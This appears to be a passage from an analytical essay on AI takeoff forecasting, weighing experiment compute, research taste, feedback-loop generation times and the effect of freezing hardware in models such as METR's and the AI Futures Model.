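Some researchers doubt that software could take off by itself. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett say that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they can't tell from it how easily labor could replace experiments.

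Erdil and Barnett cite the manufacturing estimate discussed earlier and point out that decades of better programming tools have sped up research only modestly. They admit that all this evidence is weak and don't rule out an explosion, but they consider it unlikely.

They also argue against the idea that hardware could stay frozen after full automation. An AI that can do every part of a researcher's job could probably do most other jobs too, and together those are worth far more. By their estimate, formal research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Companies would therefore use AI throughout the economy. If they are right, a model that starts with full automation and no new chips assumes that the economy has barely begun to use an AI that can do almost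 anything.

This argument is weaker for AI research than for science in general. Erdil and Barnett's main example is medical research, where they judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6 of 14 typical tasks. AI researchers don't have to prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials. Events since early 2025, when they wrote, also count against their expected order of automation. METR estimates that AI has considerably sped up Anthropic's research, while most executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect on productivity or employment. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so the speedup isn't evidence against their point about experiments.

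Rapid hiring of researchers could also explain why AI software improved so quickly while compute was growing. The same investment paid for both the researchers and the compute, so modelers can't tell from the matching growth rates which mattered more.

Research taste is the most promising way around a shortage of experiments. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labor might speed up research about 15-fold in the AI Futures Model before experiments became the limit. Better taste raises that limit because a company learns more from each experiment. He expects any very fast software takeoff to depend mainly on taste.

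But the numbers behind this argument are mostly guesswork. The AI Futures Model assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a typical one, and extends this pattern far beyond human ability. Kwa notes that an AI nine standard deviations above the typical researcher would then have about 50 times as much research taste, and has no idea whether that's realistic. Lifland says that almost nobody has publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves as models become more capable.

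The dispute matters much less if compute keeps growing. In METR's model, changing the weight of labor relative to compute hardly changes the date of 99% automation, because both are growing quickly. In simulations that reach that point around 2035, compute per coder, human or AI, is about the same as today. Experiments become scarcer mainly in simulations that get there sooner. On frozen hardware, the weight of labor can determine whether progress accelerates at all.

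### How quickly a feedback loop can repeat

Ord offers a more general reason to treat chips as slow. In most takeoff models' equations, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In reality, each pass through a feedback loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into that time.

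Ord illustrates this with an old idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. It then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the doublings together take no more than four years. But if each doubling must take at least a month, the doubling time stops shrinking after a few more rounds, and computer speed then grows very fast but only exponentially, doubling every month.

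Ord suggests that generation times range from decades for inventing a successor to today's chip-printing technology, to months for improving the main training process, to seconds for an AI to redesign the tools around itself. The shortest loops can't sustain a takeoff alone because they change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Chip loops may be too slow to contribute, since a takeoff of a few months could end before a company completed even one.

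This is a strong reason to leave the hardware feedback loop out of a forecast covering a few months, but not to leave out chips that companies have already ordered.

Minimum generation times also slow software progress, which gives hardware more time to grow. Suppose each new model takes three months to train and is ten times as efficient as the last. A millionfold improvement then takes 18 months, long enough for compute that triples every year to grow about fivefold. In the earlier example with r at 1.2 and no training delays, software improved a millionfold in less than six months, while compute grew by about 70%. The AI Futures Model's developers have since added training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

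A floor on the generation time also means that growth in compute still matters later in the takeoff. If software growth settles at tenfold every three months, compute that triples every year still supplies about 11% of the growth rate of effective compute. That share would eventually become negligible if software kept accelerating without limit.

### The circular argument for freezing hardware

Modelers often justify freezing hardware by saying they expect a short takeoff. But a takeoff is short only if the software loop is strong enough on fixed hardware, which is what these models are meant to test. If the loop is weak, the takeoff lasts longer, companies install more chips, and the reason for freezing hardware no longer applies.

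The size of the error depends on how long a takeoff the model predicts. The table uses the earlier formula for steadily growing compute, with λ = 0.6, to convert a takeoff's length on frozen hardware into its length with growing compute.

| Takeoff on frozen hardware | With compute growing 1.9-fold a year | With compute tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.9 months | 2.8 months |
| 1 year | 10 months | 9 months |
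| 3 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 years | 4.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 70 years | 8.6 years | 5.8 years |

If a frozen-hardware model predicts a three-month takeoff, freezing hardware changes the result by about a week at most. The modeler can accept the prediction because it is consistent with the reason for freezing hardware, which is that takeoff would be too short for compute to grow much. A ten-year prediction contradicts that reason, so the modeler should run the model again with growing compute.

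Checking only the median can hide the effect of freezing hardware. The assumption is reasonable for Kokotajlo and Lifland's median takeoff, but at least a tenth of their simulations last more than 70 years. With growing compute, a 70-year takeoff would last six to nine years. Freezing hardware therefore barely changes the fast simulations but greatly lengthens the slow ones. For the same reason, adding compute growth to the AI Futures Model would make very slow takeoffs less common.

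Growing-compute models avoid this problem but need a forecast of chip supply, which is less reliable for slow takeoffs, where it matters most. To shorten a 70-year takeoff to 5.8 years, compute would have to grow about 600-fold. At the slower rate in the table, it would still have to grow more than 250-fold over nearly nine years. Both METR and the AI Futures Project expect growth to slow in the 2030s if AI hasn't automated research by then, so the slowest takeoffs would probably last longer than either column shows.
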